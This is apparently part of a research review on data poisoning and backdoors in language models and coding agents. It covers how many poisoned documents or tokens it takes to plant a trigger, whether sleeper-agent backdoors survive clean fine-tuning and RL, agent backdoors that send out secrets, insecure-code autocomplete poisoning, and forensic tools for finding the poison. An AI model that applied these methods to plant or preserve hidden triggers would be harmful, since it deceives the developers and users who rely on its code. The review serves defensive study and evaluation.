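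The results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. For the ordinary-text trigger, models poisoned with dialogues produced the command for 3.3% of prompts after SFT, 3.8% after DPO and 3.2% after RL, so the later stages had little effect on the rate. Either SFT had already overwritten the behaviour, or the models had never learned it in a form that carried over to a new chat format. Testing the pretrained models in the poisoned dialogues' formats would help distinguish the two. The documents with stated rules also came in more writing styles, which could explain part of the gap.

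Poison written as dialogue can survive post-training. All of Zhang and colleagues' poison took that form, and three of their four attacks persisted. Writing gibberish or repeating a prompt may transfer to a new format more easily than producing one particular command.

An ordinary coding habit, such as a preference for one library, can also come from the many programs that import the library or from tutorials and documentation that recommend it. If Hu and colleagues are right, fine-tuning on new code might change a preference learned from programs more easily than one learned from recommendations, but none of these experiments tested that.

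### Counting documents, tokens and percentages

Hu and colleagues' 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents, far more than Souly and colleagues' 250. When Hu and colleagues used only 250, the planted command never appeared after post-training in any of five runs, which covered all three model sizes.

The two studies' poisoned documents differed in length, however: Souly and colleagues' averaged 1,680 tokens, while Hu and colleagues' figures imply about 200. By token count, Souly and colleagues' 250 documents (420,000 tokens) are therefore closer to 2,500 of Hu and colleagues' (500,000 tokens) than to 250. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command in 0.07% of single tries on rare-string prompts, and at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of those prompts.

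Zhang and colleagues' results for gibberish look similar to Souly and colleagues' when both are measured in tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attack clearly survived post-training with 1 million poisoned tokens (0.001% of the data), but not at the next level down, 100,000. Souly and colleagues' attack succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000. For this very simple behaviour, the threshold seems to lie in the low hundreds of thousands of tokens.

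There is no comparable threshold yet for the planted command. These are single runs with the rare string, apart from the last row, which is one of the three main runs:

| Model | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | At least one success in 32 tries, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4B | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
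| 4B | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

With the same 50,000 documents, results ranged from 0.6% to 20.8% and did not consistently track the share of poison or the size of the model. Chance probably explains much of this variation, since the three main runs at 4 billion parameters alone ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

For a backdoor, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, plausibly because clean text almost never contains the trigger and so offers almost no examples of what else should follow it. Adding clean text makes the poison a smaller part of the data without contradicting it.

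A preference without a trigger is different, because clean text about the same products or libraries competes with the poison. If a model matches the proportions in its data, the poison's effect should depend on its share of the text on that subject. If 250 documents recommend one package and 100,000 recommend its rival, the 250 should have little effect, even if the same number would be enough to plant a backdoor.

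Rates are also the natural measure for general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how much worse a model predicts clean text when a fraction ε of its pretraining tokens is corrupted:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model) / (perplexity of a matched clean model) − 1

How strongly Δ depended on ε varied with model size and how far training had progressed. These results don't show how many documents a backdoor needs.

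An attacker who posts poison on the web also loses most of it before training begins. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated what would happen to text posted in public comments. Only 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the simulated posts, and 5.5% of those passed the filters, so about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, and about 370 million to get the 500,000 used in Hu and colleagues' main experiment.

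### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, larger models retained more of the poisoned behavior. After RL, the ordinary-text trigger produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The single-try rates were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. But results varied widely between runs of the same size. At 1.7 billion parameters, the 32-try rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

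Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one of two competing companies, with no trigger, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Before clean SFT, the effect was about the same at every size, particularly with more poison. Afterward, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for poison that made models repeat their prompts, and there larger models were more vulnerable.

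The studies differ in too many ways to settle the disagreement. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter, so their larger models saw more data. Model size may also affect a backdoor differently from a preference, which clean post-training can alter even when no trigger is present. Souly and colleagues found that size hardly affects how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor, but this doesn't show how much of the backdoor survives clean post-training.

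### How far do these results apply to frontier models?

Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. They are extrapolating from three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters, and frontier models differ from these in more than size.

They also see far more data. Souly and colleagues' largest training run had 250 poisoned documents spread over 260 billion tokens, about one per billion, and the model still learned the backdoor. In a run of 20 trillion tokens, the same documents would be about 80 billion tokens apart. Since the Pythia backdoor faded during clean training, a model might forget much of one example before it reached the next. Nobody has tested such large gaps.

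Frontier models also get much more post-training than the 200 RL tasks that Hu and colleagues used. More training without the trigger wouldn't penalise the planted behaviour directly, but it would change the weights further, which can damage behaviour learned earlier. In a large enough dataset, a trigger made of ordinary text might appear by chance next to a correct answer, and that example would train directly against the backdoor. Many developers now add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on poison is unknown.

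For coding habits, the kind of behaviour matters at least as much as the scale. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command, which a model can memorise. They leave open whether poison could make a coding agent write subtle vulnerabilities suited to each program it edits. Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether a small, constant number of documents could plant backdoors in code. Writing such tailored vulnerabilities would require the model to produce something new and coherent each time, as did Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak, the only one of their four attacks that didn't persist.

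## Does a backdoor planted by fine-tuning survive further clean training?

Poison in the pretraining corpus has to survive the rest of pretraining before post-training begins. An attacker who fine-tunes a finished model and releases it has an easier job, because they control every fine-tuning example and can keep training until the backdoor works. After release, the backdoor only has to survive the clean training done by whoever builds on the model.

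### The sleeper agents experiment and its replications

The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and exploitable code when it stated the next. They trained other models to repeat a hostile sentence whenever a fixed string appeared. They then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

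According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these reliably removed the planted behaviour, and triggered code had up to five times the vulnerabilities. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the real trigger, so inputs that only resembled it set off the behaviour less often. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, suggests that safety training produced little gradient signal to remove the mechanism behind the trigger.

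Because Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, the experiment can't show whether models become deceptive by themselves or how many released models contain backdoors. Their RL also rewarded good conversation, whereas a company building a coding agent would reward finished programming tasks. The backdoors survived these three methods, but other methods might remove them.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* is a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. It planted only the hostile sentence, not the insecure code, in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers then tried two kinds of clean SFT on the same questions, one with ordinary helpful answers and the other with answers in the voice of a pirate.

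| Model | Optimizer | Normal answers in the planting data | Ordinary SFT | Pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Written after reasoning | Mostly worked | Worked |
| Llama 70B | Adam | Written directly | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Written after reasoning | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Written after reasoning | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Written directly | Failed | Failed |

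The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. "Written after reasoning" describes answers that a model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted before training. Hubinger and colleagues had found that training on such answers made backdoors more robust, but the replication found the opposite.

Even when training removed the backdoor, the removal was partly superficial. When the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the hostile sentence came back, so the pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. In some runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the clean training continued. Pirate training removed the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The training that worked also reduced the models'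 general ability by a fair amount.

Three backdoored models from other researchers lost their backdoors to ordinary supervised fine-tuning with little damage. In an informal test by one person, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), small models gained and lost a backdoor almost instantly. A project by alumni of MATS, a research training programme, used news from after the model's training data ended as the trigger. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers removed those backdoors but worked poorly on simpler triggers, though the gap was smaller in the larger model. A consistent effect of model size is hard to find in these results.

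### Backdoors in software-engineering agents

The test closest to real coding work comes from Zhan and colleagues, who used Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They first trained each model to respond to a certain comment in the code or task description by issuing one harmful command, which would send a file of secrets to an attacker. The data for this step consisted of 2,345 pairs of agent sessions. Each pair showed the same situation twice, once with the trigger comment followed by the harmful command, and once without it followed by the normal next step.

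The researchers then trained the model further, as an unsuspecting developer might. They ran 3,000 updates of SFT on 5,000 clean sessions in which an agent had fixed a software problem, then 150 steps of RL on a separate set of 1,600 tasks. No task appeared in more than one of the sets for planting, SFT and testing. For each test, they gave the model 100 unfinished sessions that contained the trigger and checked whether its next action was the planted command. The trigger was at a random point in the session in the main test and at the first possible point in a harder one.

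| Model | After planting | After clean SFT | After RL | Early trigger, after SFT | Early trigger, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Nearly all of the change came from SFT rather than RL. The largest change during RL was the rise from 6% to 12%, which is six sessions out of 100 in a single training run. Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether it would happen again. During RL, the command never appeared in the 100 matching sessions without the trigger, so a developer who tested only ordinary tasks would have seen nothing suspicious.

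The RL may have been too gentle to remove the backdoor, since its learning rate was a hundredth of the one used for SFT. After RL, the 7B model solved 27 of 300 test problems, up from 20, but the 30B model solved 14, down from 16. Still, Zhan and colleagues point to a similar result in a study of agents that browse the web and use other tools. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that RL that rewarded completed tasks raised the agents' success but left the attack success rate about the same.

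More SFT helped, but new data helped much more than repeated data. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 sessions lowered the 7B model's rate only from 20% to 17%. By then the model had gone through those sessions almost ten times and probably had little left to learn from them. When the researchers continued from a point near the end of that run with 4,871 sessions the model had never seen, the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 more updates. However, the new sessions came from failed attempts at the tasks, and the researchers didn't check whether training on them made the agent worse. The comparison run on the old data was also shorter, lasting only 800 updates, during which the rate stayed at 16%.

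The backdoor survived much more often in an earlier version of the experiment, in which tasks could appear in more than one dataset. After SFT, it still worked in 40% of sessions in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model. After RL, it worked in 44% and 55%, respectively. Testing on tasks the model had seen during planting may explain part of the difference, but few complete sessions appeared in both sets. Changing how the researchers divided their data moved the 3B model's result from 8% to 49%, so none of these percentages is a good estimate for another company's agent.

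### How strongly the model learned it, and which way clean training pushes

Zhan and colleagues link survival through SFT to two properties of the model at the moment the developer receives it.

One is the strength of the backdoor, meaning how much probability the model gives the planted command when the trigger is present. They define it, apart from a tiny constant, as

S = −log L

where L is the average of −log p and p is the probability of the whole planted command. The attack success rate can't show this, because the tests always took the most likely token and all three models started at 100%. The 7B model had S = 10.9, so L was about 0.00002 and the planted command had a probability of about 99.998%.

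The other is gradient compatibility, the part of the clean data's gradient that lies along the backdoor's gradient. To a first-order approximation, as with forgetting, a negative value means that the next clean update will weaken the backdoor, and a positive value means that the update will strengthen it. Clean data can have either effect without containing the trigger, because the clean examples and the backdoor use many of the same weights.

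| Model | Strength | Compatibility | Survival after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7B | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30B | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

Compatibility was negative in all three models, which fits the sharp drop during SFT. The 7B model had the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, and its backdoor survived best. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, so Zhan and colleagues also made many variants of one backdoored model. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, survival after SFT ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, survival generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

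These experiments used the earlier, overlapping data, and changing one property also shifted the other slightly. Compatibility describes only the next update and can change over the thousands that follow. The two properties therefore help explain why one backdoor lasts longer than another, but they can't predict how much of a backdoor will remain. Zhan and colleagues also show that a supplier can deliberately make a backdoor more likely to survive.

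### A backdoor that preference training switched off

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found a much more reassuring result with chat models. The planted behaviour was to answer harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the SFT data (2%) was enough for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time. Clean DPO then brought that rate close to zero in every model tested, up to 8 billion parameters. So did clean PPO, an RL algorithm that here used a reward model trained on people's preferences.

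The preference data came from a public harmlessness dataset, so it covered the kind of request the backdoor was meant to exploit. The trigger was not deliberately added to any of the clean pairs, but they still taught the model to prefer safe answers when a request was harmful. If the trigger only shifts the model from refusing to complying, strong enough training towards refusal can outweigh that shift.

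The amount of poisoned training may also matter. The chat model was trained on its 90 poisoned examples only once, whereas Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor with 1,000 updates of eight examples each. The replication of *Sleeper Agents* used at least 37 million tokens and found that backdoors planted with more training were generally more robust. The chat backdoor may have been easy to switch off partly because the model had learned it less thoroughly.

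The study describes the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, because poisoned preference data worked better on models that had already been poisoned during SFT. But in those runs, the poisoned preference training came straight after SFT, while the first backdoor was still active, so the result doesn't show that anything remained after clean DPO. A three-stage test came closer to answering the question by putting clean DPO between the poisoned SFT and a poisoned round of PPO. The PPO did not bring the backdoor back, which is consistent with the backdoor having been removed, although another method might still have recovered it.

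### Retraining on an unrelated task

Many developers will fine-tune a downloaded model for a task unrelated to the planted behaviour. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor while fine-tuning a model on coding instructions. The backdoor made the model reveal its system prompt (the developer's private instructions) once the input was long enough. They then retrained the model to sort news articles by topic.

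The backdoor had worked every time on inputs well past the length limit. After the retraining, it still worked about 40% of the time, making the model reveal its instructions instead of naming a topic. The model sorted ordinary articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a model that started out clean, so the usual accuracy check on the new task would not have detected the backdoor.

The 40% figure comes from one backdoor and one new task. The new data may also not have been entirely unrelated to the backdoor. Some news articles are long enough to meet the length condition, so the retraining may have included inputs that satisfied the trigger but had normal answers. If so, the backdoor survived some training that directly contradicted it.

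### Why the results differ

These studies disagree less than their headline numbers suggest, because they tested different things.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Clean training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Answering harmful requests | DPO on preferences about harmlessness | Over 90% | Near 0% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7B | A harmful command | SFT on similar software tasks | 100% | 20% |
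| Zhan and colleagues, 7B | A harmful command | RL on similar software tasks, after SFT | 20% | 20% |
| Wen and colleagues | Revealing the system prompt | SFT on sorting news | About 100% | About 40% |

Backdoors weakened most when the clean data directly addressed the planted behaviour. The DPO pairs opposed harmful answers, and Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated their language-switching backdoor with examples that trained against it. Zhan and colleagues' SFT data was less direct, since it covered the relevant kind of work but never showed the harmful command as a mistake. The news data covered a different task. Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments fit this pattern, as DPO on harmful requests barely affected a planted terminal command.

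Clean data should weaken a backdoor even more when it includes the trigger. Wen and colleagues tested this in a text classifier by adding clean examples that met the trigger condition but had correct labels to the poisoned training data. When the trigger was one exact length, raising the number of these examples from 20 to 100 cut the attack success rate from 97% to 78%. When any input above a certain length activated the backdoor, the same increase cut the rate only from 98% to 95%, presumably because 100 examples contradict only a small part of such a broad condition. However, the model trained on these examples while it was learning the backdoor, and the same number might have a different effect afterwards.

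An ordinary developer is unlikely to include a rare trigger in clean training data by accident. Defenders can instead plant a second, harmless backdoor with a trigger they know, hoping it will displace the unknown one. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), this step erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. Training the model to unlearn the harmless backdoor then removed almost all the rest.

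The length of further training is a poor predictor of whether a backdoor survives unless you also know the data and the learning rate. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, thousands of extra updates on familiar sessions did little to remove the backdoor, while in the Llama replication a few dozen steps at a high learning rate were enough to hide the hostile sentence. The training method also matters, but no study here compares methods fairly. DPO looks far better than RL in the table, although the DPO and RL studies used different models, data and backdoors.

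### Why an ordinary habit is easier to change

Suppose the margin (the log-odds) of a planted command against a normal one is b without the trigger and b + t with it, where b = −8 and t = 12. By the formula used for deprecated calls, the model produces the planted command about 98% of the time with the trigger and 0.03% of the time without it. A clean example shows the model a normal command without the trigger. Training on it pushes against the planted command in proportion to the probability the model gave that command, which is only about 0.0003. Clean examples therefore change b very little, and they don't involve t at all.

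If a model writes a deprecated library call 95% of the time, every training example with the new call contradicts the habit. The push against it is proportional to 0.95, almost 3,000 times as large as in the previous example. A developer can also measure the habit before and after training, choose examples that oppose it, and keep training until it is rare. The developer can't do any of this for a backdoor whose trigger they don't know.

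In this simple model, clean training would hardly ever remove a backdoor, but in Zhan and colleagues' experiments SFT removed most of it, probably because b and t aren't really separate. The language model stores both in weights that it also uses for other things, and SFT changes those weights while teaching it to handle software tasks. If that lowers b from −8 to −14, the triggered rate falls from 98% to 12% even though t is still 12. Later training could also reverse this side effect, which may be why the hostile sentence returned in some of the Llama runs.

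A habit and a backdoor therefore differ in degree. A habit that appears only in unusual situations is much like a planted backdoor if the developer's examples never include those situations. For example, a model might use an outdated call only in very old code, and the developer's examples might contain no such code.

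## How far do the effects of poisoning spread in code models?

In experiments by Hu et al. and Zhan et al., poisoned coding agents almost never produced the planted command without its trigger. But most insecure code is harder to separate from ordinary programming than a single fixed command is. A poisoned model might also write insecure code without the trigger, get worse at related security choices, or lose some of its general ability. A model can pass a test for one of these effects and still fail a test for another.

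### Autocomplete tools that suggested insecure options

Some of the earliest measurements come from Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), who poisoned two code autocompleters in *You Autocomplete Me*. One used GPT-2, a language model with just over 100 million parameters. The other was Pythia, an older autocompleter unrelated to the open language model of the same name. The researchers trained both on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories, plus at least 800 poisoned files for each insecure choice they wanted to promote. These choices were a weak encryption mode, an outdated version of a security protocol, and too few rounds of hashing when turning a password into a key.

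The simplest attack was untargeted and meant to affect every programmer who reached one of these choices. Schuster and colleagues say that several attacks raised the insecure option's share of top suggestions from under 3% to over 40%. In the GPT-2 system, that share rose to between 77% and 100%. Pythia was harder to poison. It suggested the outdated protocol first in about 40% of cases, but never suggested the weak encryption mode first.

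Poisoning barely changed general accuracy. The poisoned GPT-2 models had the right completion among their top five suggestions 92.6% to 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean model. The poison was therefore local in the sense that it didn't show up on a general benchmark, even though it affected everyone who had to choose an encryption mode.

The researchers also tried to limit the attack to a single repository, which they identified by text that appears in most of its files. This table shows how often the GPT-2 system's first suggestion was the insecure option, before and after poisoning:

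| Insecure option | Poisoned data, targeted repositories | Poisoned data, other code | Direct fine-tuning, targeted repositories | Direct fine-tuning, other code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption mode | 0.0% → 49.5% | 0.0% → 22.0% | 0.0% → 73.6% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| Protocol version | 3.3% → 46.3% | 3.7% → 25.0% | 3.4% → 69.6% | 3.0% → 0.8% |
| Rounds of hashing | 0.0% → 37.7% | 0.3% → 25.4% | 0.8% → 71.5% | 0.4% → 0.1% |

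The effect stayed almost entirely within the targeted repositories when the attacker fine-tuned the finished model directly, but it also appeared in about a quarter of the other cases when the attacker could only add files to the training data. The spread looks worse when measured by probability. For the number of hashing rounds, the average probability of the insecure option rose from 8.2% to 39.8% in the targeted repositories and from 8.0% to 36.8% elsewhere, so the two increases were similar.

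Direct fine-tuning had the opposite effect in the other repositories, where the average probability of the weak encryption mode fell from 7.7% to 0.3%. This happened because the model learned from the fine-tuning examples to suggest a secure option outside the target. A test that measures only increases in insecure suggestions would miss this change.

### Other choices in the same library

Schuster and colleagues then checked whether the poison affected untargeted options in the same two security libraries. With poisoned training data, the share of correct first suggestions fell from 41% to 29% for the protocol library and from 60% to 50% for the encryption library. In one targeted attack on the GPT-2 system, that share fell from 21% to zero, but the correct option was still among the top five suggestions 45% of the time, down from 51%. The attack had mostly moved the correct option down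 the list rather than removing it.

This is fairly direct evidence that poisoning can spread to neighbouring choices, and the general benchmark did not detect it. Only 2% of the repositories in the training data used this kind of encryption mode. If the affected options make up one completion in a thousand, a 10-point drop in accuracy on them lowers overall accuracy by 0.01 points.

Direct fine-tuning did less damage to the neighbouring choices. Accuracy fell only from 37% to 34% for the protocol library and rose from 60% to nearly 100% for the encryption library. The rise means little, because every line in that part of the test had the same correct answer. The researchers also included examples meant to preserve accuracy on these choices, so the results don't show what would have happened without them.

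### From comments to working code

Poison can also affect code that looks quite different from the poisoned examples. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) compared poison written as ordinary code with poison written inside documentation comments, which never run. They poisoned 0.2% of the fine-tuning data for a 350-million-parameter model, then gave it ten tries at each new prompt.

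The model wrote the insecure code at least once for about 42% of the prompts when the poison was in ordinary code, and for 41% when it was in comments. What it learned from the comments therefore carried over almost completely to working code. In a third version, every poisoned example left out part of the insecure code, but the model still produced all of it for about 20% of the prompts.

But the effect was uneven even on prompts of the right kind. Giving the model 50 tries raised the share of prompts that produced the insecure code only from 42% to 57%. If every prompt had carried the same risk on each try, that share would have exceeded 90%. These figures average over four vulnerabilities and several stages of fine-tuning, so differences among those may explain some of the unevenness.

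### A formatting style as the trigger

In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used a trigger that many programmers would supply without knowing it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open code model, to write vulnerable code when the program in the prompt followed a particular formatting style. Half of their poisoned training set paired that style with vulnerable code, and the other half paired unformatted programs with secure code. They trained a separate model for each of five weaknesses.

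The best-known result is that the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code in 95% of triggered cases. That figure applies to one weakness, improper input validation, on test programs that a language model had written in the same way as the training data. The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 randomly chosen real programs. The figures are the shares of completions with the planted weakness:

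| Planted weakness | Generated tests, with trigger | Generated tests, no trigger | Original model, no trigger | Real programs, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 94.9% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal | 87.6% | 12.8% | 29.3% | 29.8% |
| Command injection | 93.0% | 24.4% | 18.1% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1% | 17.7% | 20.9% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection | 67.2% | 25.3% | 19.1% | 1.0% |

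Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, and cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. On real programs, the backdoors worked less often, and the one for SQL injection hardly worked at all. This makes sense if few of the missing functions involved a database. The 83.2% for cross-site scripting is harder to explain this way, because most random Python programs don't produce web pages. The model may often have written web code where the program didn't need it, which would make the backdoor broader than its description suggests.

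The third and fourth columns show how much the models changed without the trigger. Rates rose slightly for three weaknesses and fell for the other two, by more than half for path traversal. As in the autocomplete experiment, the poison taught the model to write safer code when the trigger was absent.

Tran and colleagues also tested the models on real programs suited to each weakness, and the results were less reassuring. Without the trigger, cross-site scripting appeared in 1.2% of the original model's completions and 9.5% of the poisoned model's, or about 3 and 24 of the 251 programs.

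The spread also depended on the trigger. Tran and colleagues repeated the attack with four less distinctive formatting styles. When the trigger was absent, the models trained on these styles wrote code open to command injection in 48% to 54% of cases and code open to cross-site scripting in about 43%. Both rates are more than twice the original model's. A model that can't reliably detect its trigger will tend to show the planted behaviour elsewhere too.

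Even with the distinctive style, a smaller model evidently learned to respond to similar styles as well. Changing one of the style's settings lowered the success rate for improper input validation only from about 97% to about 91%.

One of the tested defences may have made the problem less local. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on about 8,000 secure programs in five formatting styles, including the trigger style. With the trigger, the rate of improper input validation fell from 97.6% to 88.6%, but without it the rate rose from 2.8% to 20.5%. The rate of command injection without the trigger also rose, from 22.3% to 41.6%. Tran and colleagues don't explain why secure examples would do this. They also report the same figures for command injection after a different round of fine-tuning, so a copying error is possible, and I wouldn't put much weight on the finding until someone repeats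 it.

General coding ability dropped more than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives a loss of less than 5% on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. On HumanEval, the original model scored 85.4% and the five poisoned models scored between 73.8% and 82.9%. On MBPP, the original scored 90.5% and the poisoned models scored between 80.7% and 84.4%. Only two of the ten poisoned-model scores were less than five points below the original's. The researchers compared the poisoned models with the original instead of with one fine-tuned on similar clean data, so ordinary forgetting may account for much of the loss.

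### Can one trigger set off another's behaviour?

A model may contain several backdoors, each with its own trigger. A July 2026 preprint, not peer-reviewed, tested how well a small code model keeps them apart. It reports 61 variants of a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model, all trained with LoRA, but the configurations it lists add up to 51, including a clean one. Of the eight triggers, three were comments of the kind programmers write, and five were changes to the code's structure, such as a renamed variable, that didn't affect what the code did.

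With 5% of the training examples poisoned, each comment trigger produced its own planted code about 89% of the time and another trigger's code only 0.3% of the time. The structural triggers produced their own code 29% of the time and another's 23% of the time. Some of this apparent confusion is an artefact. The five structural triggers shared only three pieces of planted code, so in 4 of the 20 possible mix-ups the output counted as wrong was actually right. The preprint calls its measure conservative for this reason, but the overlap exaggerates the confusion. A good deal of confusion would still remain if those four cases were removed.

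To check that the triggers weren't just interfering with each other, the researchers trained models on one structural trigger each and tested them on all five. The figures are the shares of prompts for which the model wrote any of the planted code:

| Trigger used in training | Response to that trigger | Response to the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed variable | 58% | 42–50% |
| Renamed function | 5% | 0–7% |
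| Rewritten constant | 45% | 45–49% |
| Inserted assertion | 63% | 47–55% |
| Inserted dead code | 46% | 35–55% |

Four of the five models responded to changes they had never seen in training almost as often as to their own trigger. The preprint concludes that they had learned to write the planted code whenever a program looked unusual. That is plausible, but the comparison omits a necessary control, which is how often the same models wrote planted code in response to ordinary programs. A model that wrote it half the time regardless of the prompt would produce a similar table. The effect spread beyond the trigger in either case, even if the models had not learned to recognise unusual code.

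The model trained on renamed functions responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time in this test, although the same kind of model had reached 55.5% in an earlier one. It looks like an exception, and the preprint says that it recognised its trigger more precisely, but a 5% response rate is too low to show whether the backdoor is specific to that trigger.

Models trained on one trigger comment also wrote the planted code for 14.5% to 22% of prompts that expressed the same idea in a full sentence, so the comment triggers did not depend entirely on exact wording. The false triggering rate on clean prompts rose from 0.5% when 1% of the examples were poisoned to 16.5% when 20% were. A trigger whose effects stay fairly local in a lightly poisoned model can therefore spread much more in a heavily poisoned one. These results come from one small model and one programming language, and larger models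 may separate triggers better.

### Tracing an effect back to a few files

A handful of poisoned files may be enough to cause broad effects. Katie Paxton-Fear reportedly needed just ten examples to plant a backdoor after her naming experiment, but only tests without the trigger could show how far its effects spread.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that removing a few files can remove a backdoor. Its tool, CodeTracer, starts with one insecure completion reported by a user and looks for the training examples responsible. A language model first describes the unsafe behaviour in general terms. The tool then searches the fine-tuning data for the 500 files most similar to the insecure code, and the language model judges which of them do the same unsafe thing.

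The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen models on 80,000 clean Python files plus 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for one of the attacks. They tested eight attacks, each with three kinds of vulnerability. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any test, and after the researchers removed the files it flagged, the attack success rate was 3% or lower in every case. Attack success stayed high with ten competing methods, most of which missed more than half of the poisoned files.

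CodeTracer finds files that resemble the bad output, but those files didn't necessarily cause it. Most of the evidence about cause comes from the removal test, where the backdoor disappeared once such files were removed. But the tool also flagged some clean files. In one test it flagged 40, a tiny share of 80,000 but twice the number of poisoned files. Some of these may have naturally contained the same unsafe pattern. If the researchers also removed these, part of the improvement could have come from removing ordinary bad examples.

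The test data matters for the same reason. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that all three unsafe patterns are common in harmless code. A low false-alarm rate is therefore impressive only if the clean files include plenty of code that resembles the poison.

These results don't establish how narrow the effects were. If the 20 files had made the model slightly worse at every security choice, removing them would probably have reversed that too, but a test that counts only the planted vulnerability would have missed both the damage and the recovery. The experiment does show that the other 80,000 files didn't sustain the backdoor after the 20 were removed.

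### Effects outside the planted behaviour

The clearest measurements of side effects come from general language models. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made a model answer harmful requests, and others changed the sentiment of its answers. The researchers compared these models with others fine-tuned on clean data, a control that Tran and colleagues' benchmark results lack.

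On three tests of common sense and school science, the differences were mostly close to zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, they ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Gains and losses partly cancel out, so the average would hide much of the change. However, fine-tuning normally causes some variation, and comparing several clean versions of each model would show how much of it the poison caused.

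The fine-tuning evidently weakened the models' refusals in general, but the usual test of a backdoor's precision didn't reveal it. In that test, which uses plain harmful requests without the trigger, most of the models did not answer. When the researchers tried thousands of other words and word fragments from the model's vocabulary, many also made the models comply. In one 4-billion-parameter model, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the candidates. The backdoored models were also easier to manipulate with ordinary jailbreaks.

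Another of their backdoors spread beyond code. The researchers trained a model to classify code as safe whenever a certain word appeared, and the model then classified non-code material as safe too, but still only when that trigger word appeared.

Some poisoning is meant to have broad effects. FunPoison, a method published in April 2026, is designed to lower a model's general coding performance, so an unchanged HumanEval score would mean the attack had failed.

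### Why an unchanged score is weak evidence

Most attackers want the opposite, because nobody will use a model that has obviously become worse. Researchers who study such attacks therefore choose training data and settings that keep ordinary behaviour steady. Tran and colleagues write this into their objective, which is to make the following sum as large as possible:

P(vulnerable code | trigger) + P(no vulnerable code | no trigger)

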